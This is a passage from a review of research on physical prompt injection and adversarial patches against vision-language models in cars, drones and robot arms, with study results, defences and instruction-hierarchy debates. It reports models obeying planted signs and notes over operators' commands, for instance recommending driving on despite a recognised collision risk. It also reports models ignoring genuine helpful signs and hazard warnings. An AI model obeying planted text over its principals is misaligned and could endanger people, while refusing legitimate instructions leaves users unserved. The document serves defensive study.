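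That kind of advantage would still be useful. Many attackers won't know which model a car runs, and the 6.67% success rate on commercial cars shows how poorly attacks can transfer. But the advantage would shrink or disappear once somebody designed an attack for the model in the car, which is easier when the carmaker builds on a model anyone can download.

#### Language, size or training data

It isn't clear which property of the VLMs made them more robust. They differ from the conventional networks in size, in the range of images they learned from and in their training on language. Some of the same researchers tried to isolate the effect of language training in a follow-up, *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026). They used a VLM to describe the shapes, colours and symbols of traffic signs, then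 trained ordinary sign networks so that their internal representation of each image moved towards the description of the correct sign. The language part is dropped after training, and the finished network works like a conventional recogniser.

They tested four network designs on two sign datasets against shadows, misleading light and printed patches. Accuracy under attack improved in every case, by 1 to 13.2 points, and none of the nine other defences they tried was as consistent. When they replaced the descriptions with irrelevant content, one network's accuracy under shadows was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training, whereas real descriptions had raised it by 12.5 points. So the gain seems to depend on the content of the descriptions, not only on the extra training signal. In a small physical test, the four networks classified photographs of a real speed-limit sign with printed patches,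 taken at four distances. The ordinary versions got 6 of the 16 cases right and the language-trained versions got 12, although the longest distance was only about 4.6 metres.

If this holds up, a carmaker could get part of a general model's robustness without the new exposure that comes from adding a component that follows written instructions. On the German signs, the best language-trained network reached 76% under shadows, compared with 80% to 87% for the fine-tuned VLMs in the earlier study, though the two papers may not have used identical attacked images. These attacks also came from fixed target models. MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave tests against attackers with direct access to the network for future work.

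#### No text to follow

The 2025 comparison also didn't test attacks that use text. Each model answered a fixed question with a sign's name, a steering direction, or a car's position. The attacked images contained shadows, patches and patterns, but no written messages for the model to act on, so the results can't show whether one of these VLMs would obey the hand-painted "bridge out" board. Fine-tuning on a narrow task might weaken a model's tendency to follow instructions, or it might leave a tendency that an attacker could exploit.

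Robustness on fixed questions may not extend to open ones either. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which driving VLMs badly misdescribed scenes, or reported things that weren't there, when the images were degraded without any attacker involved.

### Attacks aimed at driving VLMs

Two newer studies did design attacks against VLMs for driving. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested Dolphins, a VLM that describes traffic scenes and recommends what to do. The study compared a camouflage pattern made for this type of model with four older attacks made for conventional vision systems. All the tests used images from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

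| Attack | Planning | Prediction | Perception | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four older attacks | 14% to 36% | 16% to 40% | 4% to 18% | 18% to 24% |
| Attack designed for the VLM | 78% | 56% | 28% | 54% |

MohajerAnsari and colleagues used an older camouflage method that had succeeded about 97% of the time against the detectors in its original paper. Against Dolphins, its success rate averaged 24%, which independently supports the finding that VLMs resist attacks made for other models. But the redesigned pattern succeeded more than twice as often, so resistance to the old pattern is weak evidence of resistance to the next one.

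The results in the perception column are more favourable to general models. Questions about what is in the scene are the closest match to the Clemson and Munich tasks, and even the redesigned attack succeeded on them only 28% of the time. The attack did the most damage to planning, which a sign recogniser does not do. A general model may therefore perceive the scene more reliably than a narrow component and still give an attacker more to gain, because it also decides what the car should do.

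There are good reasons not to read too much into the 54%. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the attack works mainly when the attacker has full access to the model's internals. Their formal condition for success requires only that the model's answer change, which is much easier than making a car do something the attacker chose. The success rate also fell from 78% to 56% when the simulated camera moved from 5 to 10 metres away. However, a random pattern on the car never succeeded, so the model wasn't simply reacting to unusual paint.

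*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested Dolphins and two other driving VLMs, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. Three of the researchers had also worked on the Clemson and Munich comparison, so much the same group produced some of the best evidence on both sides. The team placed printed patterns on simulated advertising panels beside the road. In one scene, a pedestrian was on a crossing and the researchers tried to make the model recommend driving on. In the other, they tried to make it recommend turning towards a concrete barrier on a motorway.

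The models recommended the attacker's chosen action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with the pattern, compared with unsafe recommendations in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames without it. This measure is stricter than counting any changed answer, because the action had to be the one the attacker wanted. The longest unbroken run of bad recommendations averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, taken half a second apart, so a safeguard that waits for several frames to agree would probably have let the wrong action through.

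The patterns also made the models' descriptions less likely to mention the pedestrian. Without the patterns, about 90% to 95% of frames had a mention, compared with 21% for Dolphins, 35% for OmniDrive and 48% for LeapVAD with them. LeapVAD still recommended the unsafe action in 68% of frames at the crossing. If both LeapVAD figures cover the same frames, then in at least 16% of them its description included a pedestrian-related word and it recommended driving on anyway. However, the researchers counted mentions by searching for keywords, so a phrase such as "no pedestrians" may have counted as a mention.

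A second paper from the group, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), attributes 77% to 82% of the three models' vulnerability to the vision encoder, the part that converts an image into numbers for the language model. It also reports that patterns made for one of the models often worked on the others. If the attribution is right, these attacks work mostly by fooling perception, as the older ones did, and adding a language model did not remove that weakness.

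This evidence doesn't show that VLMs are worse than conventional networks. Fernandez and colleagues didn't run a conventional driving system through the same scenes, so we don't know how one would have performed. The patch comparison also reports no test with a harmless but equally strange poster, which would show how much of the effect comes from the attack design. Both papers measure what the models recommended, not collisions, and all the driving took place in simulation. Relying on simulation is a large limitation, given how few attacks carried over to the four commercial cars.

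The studies suggest that fine-tuned general models resist pattern attacks made for other networks much better than small conventional networks do, at least on fixed questions. No adaptive test supports the broader claim that they resist pattern attacks in general, and the studies that targeted driving VLMs give good reason to doubt it.

### What a fair comparison would need

Subtracting one study's numbers from another's would be meaningless because they measure different things. MohajerAnsari and colleagues report lost accuracy, Kong and colleagues report changed answers, and Fernandez and colleagues report frames with a particular unsafe recommendation.

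A fair test would give a narrow system and a general model the same tasks and the same attacks, and would also attack each one with patterns designed for it. The attacker would need the same access and the same number of attempts in both cases, since a weak attack can make any system look robust. Running each system's patterns on the other would show how much protection comes from the attacker not knowing the model. Both results matter because some attackers will know which model they face and others won't.

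The choice of conventional network also matters. In the 2026 sign study, four conventional networks ranged from 57% to 71% accuracy under the same shadow attack before any special training, so a researcher could make a VLM look better or worse by choosing which one to compare it with. Including a larger network trained broadly on images but not on language would help show whether language training accounts for any advantage.

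The test should also include the rest of the car and be closed-loop, meaning that the system's actions change what it sees next. The memory that Wang and colleagues found can turn a 50% success rate into 3% for an attacker hiding a sign, or 97% for one faking a sign. The software around a VLM might help or hurt it just as much. Harmless patterns would provide a control.

Adaptive attacks can also lower the break-even rate for text attacks. The 21% rate in the earlier worked example assumed that only 8% of pattern attacks succeed against the general model. If attackers redesigned their patterns and 40% of them worked, the break-even rate would fall to 5%. If 50% worked, the same share as against the old recogniser, any successful text attack would make the new car worse than the old one.

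## Why a general model can mistake what it reads for an order

The pattern attacks on driving models make a model misread the scene, but a written message can mislead even a model that reads it correctly, if the model mistakes text it comes across for an order.

### One stream of text

A language model takes its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. That sequence includes the operator's standing instructions (usually called the system prompt), the user's request and any documents the model has looked up. In a VLM, a vision encoder converts the camera image into similar numbers, which are added to the sequence. Ma and colleagues trace prompt injection in robots to this lack of strict isolation between system prompts and input from users or the surroundings.

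Developers do label the parts of the input with markers called role tags, which show whether each part came from the operator, the user or an outside source. But the tags are just more tokens in the sequence, and the model has to learn from examples what they mean. Training a model to follow instructions doesn't teach it this distinction. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* that a chatbot has to accept instructions anywhere in its input. Someone might paste in a to-do list and ask the model either to summarize it or to do everything on it, and the list looks identical in both cases.

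Older control systems mostly avoid this problem because their inputs can't contain commands. A false tank level may cause a plant controller to do something harmful, but the controller can't run the number as a new program.

### From web pages to a measurement

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the usual worry was a user typing something that overrode the developer's instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can do this without talking to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material the model will read while working, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them instead of its operator. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this on Bing's chatbot and on code-completion tools, and compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code. They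 also noted that the attack takes less technical skill than earlier attacks on machine learning, and that images could carry the instructions. Researchers have since tried using images to attack drones and a robotic vehicle, work that Schneier (2026) brought to a wider audience in *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs*.

The same failure can happen without an attacker. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues simulated an email client in which a model was told to summarise messages and never act on requests inside them. When one message about a team-building event asked for a confirmation by reply, the model sent one.

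Their paper also proposes a way to measure the problem. Let *g*(*s*, *d*) be the model's range of possible outputs for a task *s* and some data *d*, and let *x* be an extra instruction unrelated to either. The separation score is the average of

*D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

where *D* measures how different two ranges of outputs are. The first has the extra instruction among the data, where the model should merely process it, and the second has it in the task, where the model should carry it out. A model that ignores the boundary behaves the same way in both cases and scores zero.

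Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so the researchers built a test from 9,160 cases, each with an extra instruction and a word whose appearance in the output indicates that the model followed it. In one case, the task is to judge whether a statement about a product launch is positive or negative, and the extra instruction asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question. The practical score takes the cases where the word appears when the extra instruction is part of the task, and gives the percentage of them where the word doesn't appear when the instruction is part of the data instead. If a model produced the word in 80 cases when the instruction was in the task, and in 60 of those same cases when it was in the data, it would score 25%.

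None of the tested models achieved high separation between instructions and data. Better prompts and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. The models are now at least two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The extra instructions were also harmless, and a model might well answer a question about crows but refuse to send somebody's files to a stranger.

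*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), a paper by some of the same researchers, changes the model itself. It gives each token one internal representation when the token belongs to an instruction and another when it belongs to data. The representation is a long list of numbers, and for data each pair of numbers is rotated by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). After ordinary training with no examples of attacks, separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of standard versions of the same models. The average success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. This change to the model's design makes the distinction between instructions and data easier to learn, but doesn't enforce it.

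### How a model judges who is speaking

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models internally track the source of text. They placed identical passages inside different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. When they applied it to a conversation about gardening, the style of the text affected the classifier's reading more than the tags did. Passages in which the model had reasoned to itself scored 85% as its own reasoning, and still did after the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's words.

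This confusion seems to matter for attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make AI agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, and the agents worked with text, not cameras and motors.

Role tags do influence what a model does, but nothing forces it to respect them. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that providers deliberately train models to trust system and user text above text from outside tools, and that ordinary training data reinforces the habit because the model usually obeys system and user text in recorded conversations. It also cites attacks that work by forging the tags, which would be pointless if models ignored them.

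### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have found a reliable fix for one well-known case of data turning into commands. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a query, the visitor can type SQL and have the database run it. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value, even if it contains SQL.

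In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against assuming that prompt injection can be fixed in the same way as SQL injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains that a database treats commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, marking data and training models to rank instructions all try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. Prompt injection may therefore never be as fully preventable as SQL injection.

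David C prefers to call the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary one. For a language model, the advice is to make such an attack less likely and less damaging, and to consider leaving the model out if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, which is a demanding standard for a car.

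*ASIDE* gives some reason to think the missing distinction between instructions and data is a feature of current designs and not of language models as such. But a machine that works among people sometimes has to obey what it reads, as a car does with some roadside signs, whereas a database never has to obey a customer's name. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have to decide whether to obey a sign.

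### A deceived sensor and misplaced authority

Liu and colleagues' distinction between a distorted image and a correctly read sign also matters for defence. More robust perception could stop a printed pattern from making a car turn into a field, but it doesn't help when the model correctly reads a board directing the car there, since a sharper camera would only let the model read the board from further away.

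A car that obeys the board has misjudged its semantic authority, which is what a piece of text is allowed to change in a system's behaviour, as distinct from what the text means. Liu and colleagues argue that filters for malicious text can't prevent this mistake because the text may be innocent. An arrow and the words "deliveries this way" are harmless, but they shouldn't redirect a robot carrying a patient's lunch. A robot has to determine which of its goals and skills a text may affect, and whether the text may alter its safety rules.

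Narrow components can fail this way too. A reader commenting on Schneier's post imagined children's backpacks printed with a speed-limit sign, which many ordinary cars would recognise. A car that obeyed the sign would have identified it correctly but mistaken it for the limit on that road.

### Text that a machine has to act on

A self-driving car should probably follow a road worker's handwritten detour board, even though the board has no official format and contradicts the car's map. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call the difficulty of telling which signs to follow "trust boundary confusion". In their example, the same instruction to turn right can guide a car around a roadblock, direct it to a car park it doesn't need, or send it over a cliff.

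The researchers tested seven vision-language models on two tasks, editing images and planning a household robot's actions. Some pictures contained helpful text, such as a notice that the paint on a table was still wet, and others contained misleading text. A model counted as following the text if its plan moved closer to the text's goal than to the user's. The researchers also tried a defence in which one call to the model lists all the text in the picture, a second judges whether it is helpful or misleading, and a third makes the plan.

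| Model | Followed misleading text | Followed helpful text | Misleading, with the judging step | Helpful, with the judging step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
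| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

GPT-5 would get a perfect score on a test that counted only attacks, but it also ignored about 96% of the helpful text. A car that did that would drive past the detour board. Most of the models could pick out more than 80% of the text when asked, so inability to read it wasn't the main reason for ignoring it. Chang and colleagues conclude that most models follow misleading text more readily than helpful text, but these figures show that only for Claude, perhaps because they cover just one of the two tasks.

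Removing all text works no better. When the researchers added a filter that treated any embedded instruction as an attack, GPT-4o followed neither the misleading text nor the helpful text. Their demonstrations show models both ignoring text they should follow and following text they should ignore. A robot arm without the judging step moved a toy despite a handwritten wet-paint warning, and a driving model ignored a "Road Closed" sign in one scene and obeyed a billboard in another.

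The judging step did much better, but it is quite crude. If it classes a text as helpful, the system drops the user's instruction and acts on the text alone. A "Road Closed" sign should change a car's route but not its destination, so this rule gives the sign too much authority. Anyone who can fool the judge also gets a great deal of control. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that three model calls may be too slow for driving, and that fields such as medical robotics need finer rules.

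#### A warning on a machine

If any warning can stop a machine, anyone who can produce one can put it out of action, even though stopping, the usual way to obey a warning, looks like the safe choice. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested this by giving false spoken safety alerts to a simulated household robot run by each of four models. The alerts reached the model as a written transcript.

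When the system prompt told the models to trust what they heard, the five most effective alerts stopped the robot in 67.6% of trials on average. A prompt that told the models to treat all audio as unreliable reduced this to 11.7%, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of real hazards. Every prompt that reduced false stops also weakened the response to real hazards. Removing the safety training from one model hardly changed how often it stopped (from 13.8% of trials to 14.5%), so the behavior seems to come from following instructions in general.

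Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models resisted false alerts better when the camera could check them. The evidence for this is thin. It rests mainly on one alert about a fault inside the robot, and another alert that the camera couldn't check misled the models hardly more often than the visible ones did. Their advice to check where a warning came from before it reaches the model is sounder, since the model can't recognise a voice from a transcript. The source of a printed warning on a machine is harder to check because there is no voice to identify.

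#### A label on a medicine

A medicine label mixes facts with instructions, and the instructions are for different readers. A hospital robot that fetches medicines has to rely on the label for the drug's name and expiry date, and it should follow a line about keeping the bottle refrigerated. A line about taking two tablets a day is for the patient. Nothing on the label should determine which patient receives the drug. All of this text may be genuine and correctly read, but the robot should not treat it all the same way, so marking the whole label "trusted" or "untrusted" would be wrong.

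### Training models to rank their sources

The main counterargument is that models can learn whose instructions take priority. OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy in 2024. In its current form, the system prompt ranks highest, followed by the application developer, the user, and then anything returned by a tool, such as a web page. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes an idealised view in which a model that respects this order would not let a retrieved document override even a simple system prompt.

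Training has helped models handle conflicting instructions. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trained models to reason about which instruction ranks higher before they answer. The models' performance on conflicts improved by about 20 percentage points, and attack success rates fell by up to 20 points. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations near the top as more serious.

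The most detailed results come from OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which trained GPT-5-Mini against another model that kept looking for conflicting instructions GPT-5-Mini would handle wrongly. GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When people adapted their attacks to the model, it resisted them 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8%. The training made it slightly worse in ordinary use, as its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

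About 12% of the adaptive attacks still worked, so this defence gives a much weaker guarantee than a parameterised query. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human attackers succeeded almost 100% of the time against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. They suspect that training teaches models to recognise familiar attacks but not to track where text comes from. The OpenAI model also resisted kinds of attack that weren't in its training, which is some evidence against that suspicion.

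For machines in public places, the ranking itself causes trouble. Guo and colleagues define it exactly. Start with every possible response, *B*<sub>0</sub>, and go through the sources from highest to lowest. If source *i* allows the set of responses *C<sub>i</sub>*, then

*B<sub>i</sub>* = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C<sub>i</sub>*, unless that leaves nothing, in which case *B<sub>i</sub>* = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub>.

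If a model ranks its sources of instructions, a lower source can narrow the choices a higher one leaves open but can never override it. Suppose the user tells a car to drive straight on and a sign ahead reads "Road Closed". The car can't obey both, so if it ranked text in the scene below its user, it would ignore the sign.

The operator could fix this case with a higher-ranking rule to obey road signs. The model would then have to determine whether a board is a real road sign. The hierarchy can't help, because a billboard, a prank sign and a council notice all arrive through the same camera with the same rank. The training tasks in *IH-Challenge* avoid this kind of judgement, since each message has a known role and ambiguous tasks that a program couldn't grade were left out. *ASIDE* also depends on knowing in advance which text is data, which is reasonable for an email client but doesn't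 determine which signs a car should obey.

Liu and colleagues propose recording, for every piece of information, its source, its level of authority and what it may influence. Text in the surroundings could then inform a robot's understanding of the scene but never override the authenticated user's goal. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, want genuine safety signs to override the user's instruction. The two positions are compatible if a sign may block an action or a route but may not set a new goal. A system following that rule would still obey the "Road Closed" sign but would not choose a patient based on the medicine label.

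The handwritten detour is a harder case, because it is an instruction about where to drive and there is no way to verify the source of a cardboard sign. The car would need other evidence, such as cones, a works vehicle or a closure in live traffic data, and would have to stop or ask for help if it found none. An attacker could also put out cones, but that takes more effort than writing a sign.

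## Experiments with misleading text in front of drones, cars and robot arms

The two most detailed experiments on text placed in a machine's surroundings are in *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), which tested drones and driving systems, and *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026), which tested the model that plans for a robot arm. The attacks' success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the task and the text.

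### Drones and a driving agent

Researchers at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University published CHAI ("command hijacking against embodied AI") in 2025 and revised it in 2026. They tested two VLMs: GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and InternVL2.5 8B, an open model small enough to run on a robot's own computer.

Both models performed three tasks. In the landing test, a drone making an emergency landing had to choose between a crowded rooftop and an empty one. In the driving test, a published system called DriveLM prompted the model with a series of questions about a street photograph, including what the car should do. The tracking test used CloudTrack, a system for following objects from the air, to look for a particular police car. A detector picked out the cars in view, and the VLM checked which matched the description.

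Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who can put text where the camera will see it but can't touch the machine or break into its software. The attacker knows the model's task and system prompt but not how the model works inside, and can test attacks on the same model beforehand. Burbano and colleagues consider this realistic because system prompts often appear in product documentation or leak. That seems fair for a drone built on a public model, but less so for a car whose maker keeps its software secret.

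An attack counted as a success if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The researchers prepared the text using one set of images and tested it on another.

| Task | Model | New images, no misleading text | New images, with text | Original images, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 52.2% | 66.4% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
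| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% | 54.7% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 15.0% | 66.5% | 92.5% |

The paper's introduction and UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* both give a peak of 95.5% for tracking, but the highest figure in the paper's results tables is 92.5%. The university's article also gives 68.1% for landing, while the revised paper gives 72.8%, so the 95.5% may be left over from an earlier version.

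GPT-4o almost never gave the attacker's answer when there was no text, so nearly all of the attack's success rate against it comes from the text. When driving, InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the new images even without misleading text. The text raised that to 51.3%, an increase of 18 points, but each figure has a margin of error of about 15 points. Most of the 51.3% therefore reflects InternVL's poor driving rather than the effect of the text.

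The tracking results have the highest rates in the study, but they are its weakest evidence that general models follow orders from strangers. In the paper's example, the text misidentified an ordinary car and didn't order the drone to do anything. Writing on a car is normally good evidence of whose car it is, and a person watching from the air might well have made the same mistake. A narrow component trained to read vehicle markings would have a similar weakness.

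Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task as a closed-loop test in AirSim, a drone simulator, with one clear roof and one covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof without the attack, but landed on the debris in 92% of runs with it. Of the drone and driving results, this is the best support for the claim that an outsider's text can change what a machine physically does, not just what a model recommends, though it covers one simulated scene and one kind of decision.

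### How far a plain sign gets

Many of the plain signs in CHAI didn't work, so an attack through text doesn't always take less skill than one through a pattern. In two of the paper's opening examples, somebody holds up a sign meant to make a car drive on, but GPT-4o correctly stops for the pedestrians.

Against GPT-4o, plain signs succeeded 25.5% of the time in the study's landing task, and fully tuned signs 72.8%. The gap was smaller in driving (66.2% and 84.2%, counting only attempts to make the car proceed) and smaller still in tracking (86.5% and 92.0%). The researchers had prepared the text for the plain signs too, so a passer-by's improvised attempt would probably do worse.

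The effort an attacker needs therefore depends a lot on the task. Fooling the tracker took much less effort than reliably diverting the drone. Diverting the drone required access to the same model and repeated trials on it, which is closer to designing a pattern than to painting a board.

The apparent danger of misleading text also depends on which attack method a tester uses. SceneTAP, an earlier automated method, succeeded against GPT-4o only 6.3% of the time in the landing task, so anyone who tested the drone with SceneTAP alone would have wrongly judged it nearly immune. Adaptive attacks exposed the same mistake in research on patterns.

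CHAI includes no comparison with a system that lacks a general model. Burbano and colleagues state that simpler perception networks can't fall for these attacks. That follows almost by definition for orders written on a sign, but it is less obvious for false labels, and the study didn't test the claim.

### A small car in a corridor

In a physical test, the researchers drove a small robotic car through the halls of a university engineering building. A second small car blocked its way, so the correct command was to stop. They then placed printed text either on the second car or beside the route.

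| Model | No text | Text on the other car | Text beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

The "at least 87%" in the paper's summary is the lower of the two GPT-4o results. Burbano and colleagues define success here as a collision, but they describe measuring it by photographing the scene from the car in different positions and lighting. The rates therefore probably measure how often the command was wrong, not how often the car crashed. The condition without text had no sign at all, so it can't show how much of the effect unrelated text would have had.

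GPT-4o's explanations show that it detected the problem. In one case, it described the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. In another street scene, with a real stop sign, the added text led it to recommend a left turn.

### Notes on a sorting table

In August 2026, Samarakoon and colleagues at the Singapore University of Technology and Design studied a task in which a robot arm has to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets while a paper note lies on the table. They photographed the table from above and gave each photograph to a VLM with the operator's command. The model answered with the item to pick up, the basket to put it in and a short reason, but the arm did not move.

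The experiment used three arrangements of the table, three versions of the command and 21 notes, one of which was a harmless greeting. Each combination ran ten times on each of three models, for a total of 5,670 trials. An attack counted as successful only if the item and basket matched the outcome that particular note was meant to cause.

| Operator's command | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
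|---|---|---|---|
| Names the basket | 19.2% | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Names the item and the basket | 30.0% | 25.7% | 2.8% |
| States the whole sorting rule | 31.8% | 41.2% | 7.0% |
| All commands | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

The harmless greeting served as a control. It never caused an error, which shows that not just any piece of paper on the table would have confused the models.

All three models did worst when the operator spelled out the whole rule, even though a more complete command might seem to leave less room for interference. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that a stated rule gives a note something to overwrite. Some notes worked only when the command stated a rule.

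Success rates varied widely between notes. The researchers sorted the 20 misleading notes into four groups of five. One group never fooled any model. Another succeeded in about 72% of trials on GPT-4o, 70% on Gemini and 11% on Qwen. An attacker has no reason to use the notes that fail, so for GPT-4o and Gemini these figures indicate the danger better than the overall rates of 27.0% and 29.4%.

A note's success also depended on the model. One note worked every time on Gemini under two of the three commands but never worked on GPT-4o or Qwen. Only two of the 20 notes succeeded at meaningful rates on all three models. Not knowing which model a robot runs therefore hinders an attacker who uses text too, though less than it does with most patterns, because anybody can leave several notes.

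### Models that mention the note they obey

In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's stated reason referred to the note. Samarakoon and colleagues call this "conscious compliance". The models' output described the note's content correctly and gave it as the reason for departing from the operator's command.

"Conscious" is a stronger word than the evidence supports. The researchers detected references by searching for keywords, and the answer format put the reason after the choice of item and basket, so the model may have been justifying a choice it had already made. Still, a simple monitor could stop a robot for a check when its plan cites text that the operator never mentioned.

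The failed attacks are harder to interpret. In most of them the model didn't mention the note. It explicitly rejected the note in the rest, which made up 29.6% of failed attacks for Gemini, 20.2% for Qwen and 11.2% for GPT-4o.

Qwen mentioned notes less often than the other models (in about 24% of trials, against 35% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini), but it also seems to have been better at refusing them. Attacks on Qwen succeeded 90 times and it explicitly rejected notes about 345 times, so it obeyed only about 21% of the notes it mentioned. The same calculation gives about 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that Qwen resisted mainly because it gave little attention to text, and that it always complied when it mentioned a note, but their figures contradict the second conclusion.

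The resistance should last longer if Qwen was rejecting the notes than if it was failing to detect them. If Qwen failed to detect them, a more noticeable note might have worked, and a later version with better vision might be easier to hijack. The keyword search is too crude to show how often each happened.

### Three simple defences

The Singapore group then repeated the attacks with three defences. The first added an instruction to ignore any text in the scene. The second sent the photograph, the original command and the proposed plan to the same model in a separate call, and asked it to correct the plan if it didn't follow the command. The third used software to find and cover any text in the photograph before the model received it.

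| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering the text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These are large improvements for very little engineering. But the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o (6.7%) weren't spread evenly. When the operator had stated the full sorting rule, two of the notes still worked in every trial, even though the system prompt told the model to ignore them. Those two account for about half of the remaining successes, and the defence would do little to stop an attacker who found them.

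Covering the text worked perfectly, but it also left the robot unable to read. None of the defences reduced performance on the sorting task, because putting a banana in a basket doesn't require reading. Samarakoon and colleagues point out that robots do need to read warehouse shelves, kitchen packaging and medicine labels. The hospital robot in the earlier example couldn't find the right drug if every label in its camera image were blanked out. Chang and colleagues' text filter had the same drawback.

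The second check keeps the labels readable, so it looks like the most promising of the three for general use. But since it compares the plan with the original command, a car that left its planned route because of a genuine "Road Closed" sign would probably fail it. The check also needs another call to the model for every plan, and that delay is acceptable for a sorting table but not for a car at speed.

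The researchers tested all three defences only on the original 20 notes, so the zeros apply only to those notes. They left testing with notes designed to get past the defences for future work.

In the earlier worked example, adding a general model to a car made it riskier once more than 21% of text attacks succeeded. That example used invented numbers of attempts, and the models here were tested on sorting fruit rather than driving. But with the same notes, attacks succeeded more than 21% of the time against two of these models and well below 21% against the third, and any of the defences brings all three rates below 21%. This variation doesn't fit very well with the claim that general models as a class are too easy to steer with text.

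### Why the two sets of rates don't compare

GPT-4o is the only model in both studies. Attacks on it succeeded 72.8% of the time in the drone landing task and 27.0% of the time at the robot arm's sorting table. The gap probably has more to do with how the researchers chose the text than with a difference between drones and robot arms. Burbano and colleagues tuned their text against the model and reported the success rate of the tuned text, while Samarakoon and colleagues wrote their notes in advance and averaged over all of them, including the five that never worked.

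If the Singapore researchers had reported only the most successful of their four groups of notes, GPT-4o's rate would have been about 72%, almost the same as in the landing task. That match wouldn't mean much either, because a model guessing between two rooftops has an even chance of giving the attacker's answer, whereas the sorting attacks usually needed a particular basket out of three, and some also needed a particular item. The baselines differ too. CHAI's is a scene without any sign, where InternVL often gave the attacker's answer, while the Singapore study's is a scene with a harmless note, where the error rate was zero.

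The tests also differ in how close a successful attack comes to physical harm. In the AirSim test, a successful attack makes a simulated drone land in debris, while at the sorting table it makes a model propose putting a plastic banana in the wrong basket, with no robot arm to carry out the proposal. Both results are still evidence of what text a model will follow.

### Robots with models from 2026

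All of the models in these two studies were released before 2026, and the newest models might behave differently. In Chang and colleagues' household test, for example, GPT-5 ignored nearly all text, whether misleading or helpful. No published test found so far gives a success rate for misleading text against a robot, drone or car running a model released in 2026.

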